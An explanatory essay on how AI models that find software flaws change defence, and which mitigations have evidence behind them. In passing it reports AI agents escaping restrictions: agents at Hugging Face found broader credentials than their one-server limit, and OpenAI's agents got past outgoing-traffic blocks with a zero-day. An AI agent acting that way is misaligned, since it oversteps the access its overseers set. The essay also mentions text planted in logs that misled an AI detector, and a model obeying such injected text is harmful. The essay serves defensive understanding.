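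Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic flaws either, in which the program runs as written but its instructions are wrong. Mythos Preview found ways to log in to web applications without a password. It also found a flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass a certificate check. The criminal zero-day that Google reported in May was also a logic flaw. Attackers will probably rely more on logic flaws as memory flaws become rarer. Older automated tools seldom find logic flaws, so AI may make a bigger difference in finding them than in finding memory flaws.

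### Memory tagging

Hardware such as Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement can do some of the same checking for old code. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*, the processor labels each 16-byte piece of memory with a 4-bit tag, and pointers meant to use that memory carry the same tag. If the tags don't match, the access fails and the program crashes. The tags take up about 3% of memory and reportedly slow programs only slightly.

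Four bits allow only 16 tags, so if the processor chose them at random, a stray pointer would have the right tag about one time in 16. That would be weak protection against someone who could keep guessing, but the tags act much like a lockout because every wrong guess causes a crash, which in the kernel takes down the whole machine. An attack that needed two lucky matches would crash the machine about 255 times on average before it worked.

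In May 2026 the security company Calif announced what it believed to be the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with memory tagging. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 processor. Clubic's *Claude Mythos aide une équipe à casser la protection phare des Mac* (2026) reports that the team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit on 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and write the exploit, but people devised the way past the tagging.

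Clubic contrasts the five days this took with the five years Apple is thought to have spent on the protection. The comparison is a little unfair, because Apple can patch the flaws Calif used, and the tags will still block attacks that use other flaws. Calif wrote that Apple never meant the protection to be hacker-proof. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple had a fix, so it is unclear from its announcement whether the exploit defeated the tags or avoided accesses they would have blocked. Still, experts with an AI model needed only a week to get past one of the strongest protections on any personal computer.

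### Sandboxes and smaller targets

Chrome's site isolation, which gives each website its own process, contains ordinary flaws as well as Spectre. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 94 flaws, reported from 2014 to 2018, that let one website access another's data, all of which site isolation covers. Reports of such flaws fell from nine to two in six months. Numbers this small could partly reflect chance, but a fall is what one would expect.

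A sandbox forces an attacker to find another flaw, which a capable model may be able to do. Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, researchers worked with the model to build a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of any visitor's computer.

Layered defences that force attackers to chain several flaws weaken quickly as attackers get better at finding them. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw at each of four boundaries has a 6% chance of completing the chain. At 90% per boundary, the chance is 66%.

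Owners can also give attackers less code to search. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which leaving out features that a given system didn't use cut the Linux kernel's attack surface, the part an attacker can reach, by 50% to 85%. One company used a language model to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that runs before a user logs in. Red Hat dismissed one reported kernel flaw partly because its products don't include a feature that the exploit needs. Even a highly skilled attacker can't exploit missing code, but the flaws that matter most may be in features that nobody can do without.

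### Segmented networks and outgoing traffic

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only necessary traffic between them. Mogull recommends it especially for systems that their owners can't patch, preferably with firewalls from more than one maker at critical points, so that a single exploit can't get through them all.

Experience so far is mixed. Separate accounts for each part of Zero Energy did not stop GPT-6 Astra, and at Hugging Face a credential limited to one server confined an agent only until other agents found better credentials. Lbath and colleagues found no measured results for isolating unpatchable systems or for zero trust, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. Companies rarely have two similar networks to compare, which may explain why there is so little evidence for such common advice.

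*The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) argues more broadly for barriers between the stages of an attack. Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw, and he has since found it again with several other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.1. He concludes that defenders should assume attackers will find flaws, and concentrate on limiting what they can do next.

One of his barriers is a hardware key for logging in, which makes a phished password useless on its own. Google began using such keys around 2010 and reports no successful phishing of an employee's credentials since. Another is to block all outgoing traffic from servers except connections the owner has approved. Attackers who exploited a flaw in the logging program log4j in December 2021 generally needed the compromised server to fetch more code from outside. He also recommends letting computers run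 only approved programs, so that a caller posing as a technician can't persuade an employee to install malware.

Provos estimates that these three controls would have impeded, though not necessarily stopped, about 65% of the public breaches he examined. The intruders in those cases had no reason to look for a way around the controls, because their victims didn't have them. OpenAI's agents faced a similar restriction on outgoing traffic and got past it, though only with a zero-day.

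Provos also proposes letting support workers open only the customer record attached to a current request for help. This addresses a weakness that layers of defence can share, a single login that opens everything. In 2020, attackers who tricked their way into Twitter's internal tools hijacked more than 130 accounts, because those tools could change any user's account. Under Provos's rule, a stolen login would have reached only a few accounts.

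### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers. If the proof's assumptions are true, even a skilled and patient attacker cannot use those inputs to make the program violate the specification. Spectre violated the common assumption that work a processor discards leaves no trace. Lbath and colleagues note that verified systems have failed mostly where they connect to unverified code.

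AI could make proofs much less work to produce. One company reports that language models helped prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. The FFmpeg flaw shows the risk of limiting the input size. It appears only when a video frame has 65,536 slices, whereas an ordinary frame has a handful. A proof that covered only frames with up to 1,000 slices would not have revealed the flaw.

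Proving that a program can't crash also leaves most of what people want from it unproven. For example, a login page could accept any password without crashing. To rule that out, somebody has to specify exactly who should be let in, and language models did poorly on one benchmark that tested writing code, specification and proof together.

### Fast patching

A correct patch permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which silent updates reached half of the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41.

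Attackers began exploiting the PaperCut flaws four days after disclosure. If computers update at a steady rate, silent updates would protect about 10% of them in that time, and manual updates about 7%. Protecting 90% in four days would require half of the still-unpatched computers to update every 29 hours.

Organisations often delay updates because they fear breaking something, though this may happen less often than they expect. In one study of automatic security updates to software components, 3% stopped the program from building. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing security fixes immediately instead of in the next scheduled update, and designing them to install without a restart.

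Provos thinks defenders can't win this way, because attackers can find flaws faster by spending more on computing, while installing patches takes as long as before. That is persuasive for companies that take weeks to update, but less so for browsers and phones, whose makers can push a fix to most users without asking anyone. Even those makers reveal the flaw when they publish the fix, though, and delivering a patch before attackers can read it remains an open problem.

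### How fifteen mitigations scored

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed mitigations. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, confirmed over several years or by a second organisation. Any measured result on real software is enough for a moderate grade. For either grade, the evidence can't come only from a company that sells the defence or the AI model behind it.

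| Evidence | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Strong | Memory-safe languages |
| Moderate | Reducing the attack surface; scanning one's own code; AI-written patches with human review; automatic updates of components; updates by default; compartments such as site isolation |
| Weak | AI-assisted formal verification; requiring proof with each reported flaw; automatic checking of patches; zero trust; isolating unpatchable systems; running several independent versions; AI-based intrusion detection; restricting access to AI models |

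Established design practices got the best grades partly because they have been around longer. An AI tool introduced in 2026 can't have several years of results yet, so a weak grade often means only that good evidence doesn't exist yet.

But the way the practices work is also a reason. A programming language that forbids an access forbids it to every attacker, however clever or patient, while an intrusion detector has to recognise behaviour that an attacker can change. One vendor reported that 80% of its AI system's alerts over 120 days were correct. In a separate test, an AI that sorted alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by an attack. In another, text planted in the logs misled the model reading them, which shows that attackers can also target such a detector directly.

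Lbath and colleagues found no study that had tested any of the 15 defences against an AI attacker. ExploitGym comes closest, but the V8 sandbox is the only protection it tested that is on the list. The grades therefore describe how well these defences worked against people and older tools.

### Who gains in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit in the end, though they expect attackers to benefit first if AI companies are careless about releasing their models. Their precedent is automated testing with random input, which became a standard way for developers to find their own mistakes despite fears that it would mostly help attackers. Developers can likewise run an AI model on new code before anyone else sees it. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* reaches a similar conclusion about the long term, but predicts a more dangerous period first,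 because finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, is more pessimistic. It argues that the central risk is that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automation. A criminal can let an agent act unsupervised and ignore the damage from its mistakes, but a hospital can't do that with its own systems.

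In a simple model, a program has 100 exploitable flaws, its developers find and fix 90% of them before release, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. The attacker is then more than 99% likely to find at least one. That chance falls to 39% if the developers find and fix 99% of the flaws, and to 23% if they find and fix 90% but the program started with only five. Better searching alone may not be enough to protect a program with many flaws, so the optimists' case depends heavily on developers writing fewer of them.

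The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, the attacker's chances will be lower than these.

AI can also help with repairs. Linux kernel maintainers merged every fix that one AI agent had adapted for older versions, and maintainers accepted 69% of another programme's patches. But a language model working alone on a benchmark introduced new vulnerabilities. Provos thinks AI also makes barriers cheaper to build, because one engineer with AI help can now do most of the work of restricting a company's outgoing traffic, which used to take several scarce specialists.

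Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) rejects the idea that either side has a permanent advantage. It instead distinguishes flaws by how easily people can find, verify and patch them, which seems more useful than a single forecast. Defenders are well placed to protect a browser, whose maker has the source code, a security team and automatic updates, but badly placed to protect equipment that nobody maintains.

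### Devices that nobody can patch

Mogull expects most of the harm to come from systems such as old home routers, industrial equipment and decades of software that companies wrote for their own use. When an AI finds a flaw in a device that can't accept a fix, only attackers gain. Keeping a program's source code secret gives little protection, because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled version. Carlini and colleagues used this ability to find flaws in smartphones' built-in software.

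Some of these devices could accept an update if anyone wrote one. AI may help there, since the updates are missing mainly for lack of labour. Other devices accept only updates signed with a key that their maker has lost or won't use, or hold their program in memory that can't be rewritten. Their owners have to replace or isolate them. If owners replace a particular model at an even rate over ten years, half of the devices will still have the flaw five years after somebody finds it.

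Isolation can work well for a factory controller. A newer machine in front of it can pass on only a few kinds of message and limit how often they arrive, which would block exploits that need thousands of tries. That machine needs prompt patches, because everything behind it depends on it. A home router is harder to isolate, because its purpose is to connect the home to the internet. Replacing it is usually the only complete remedy, but the owner may never learn that it needs replacing.
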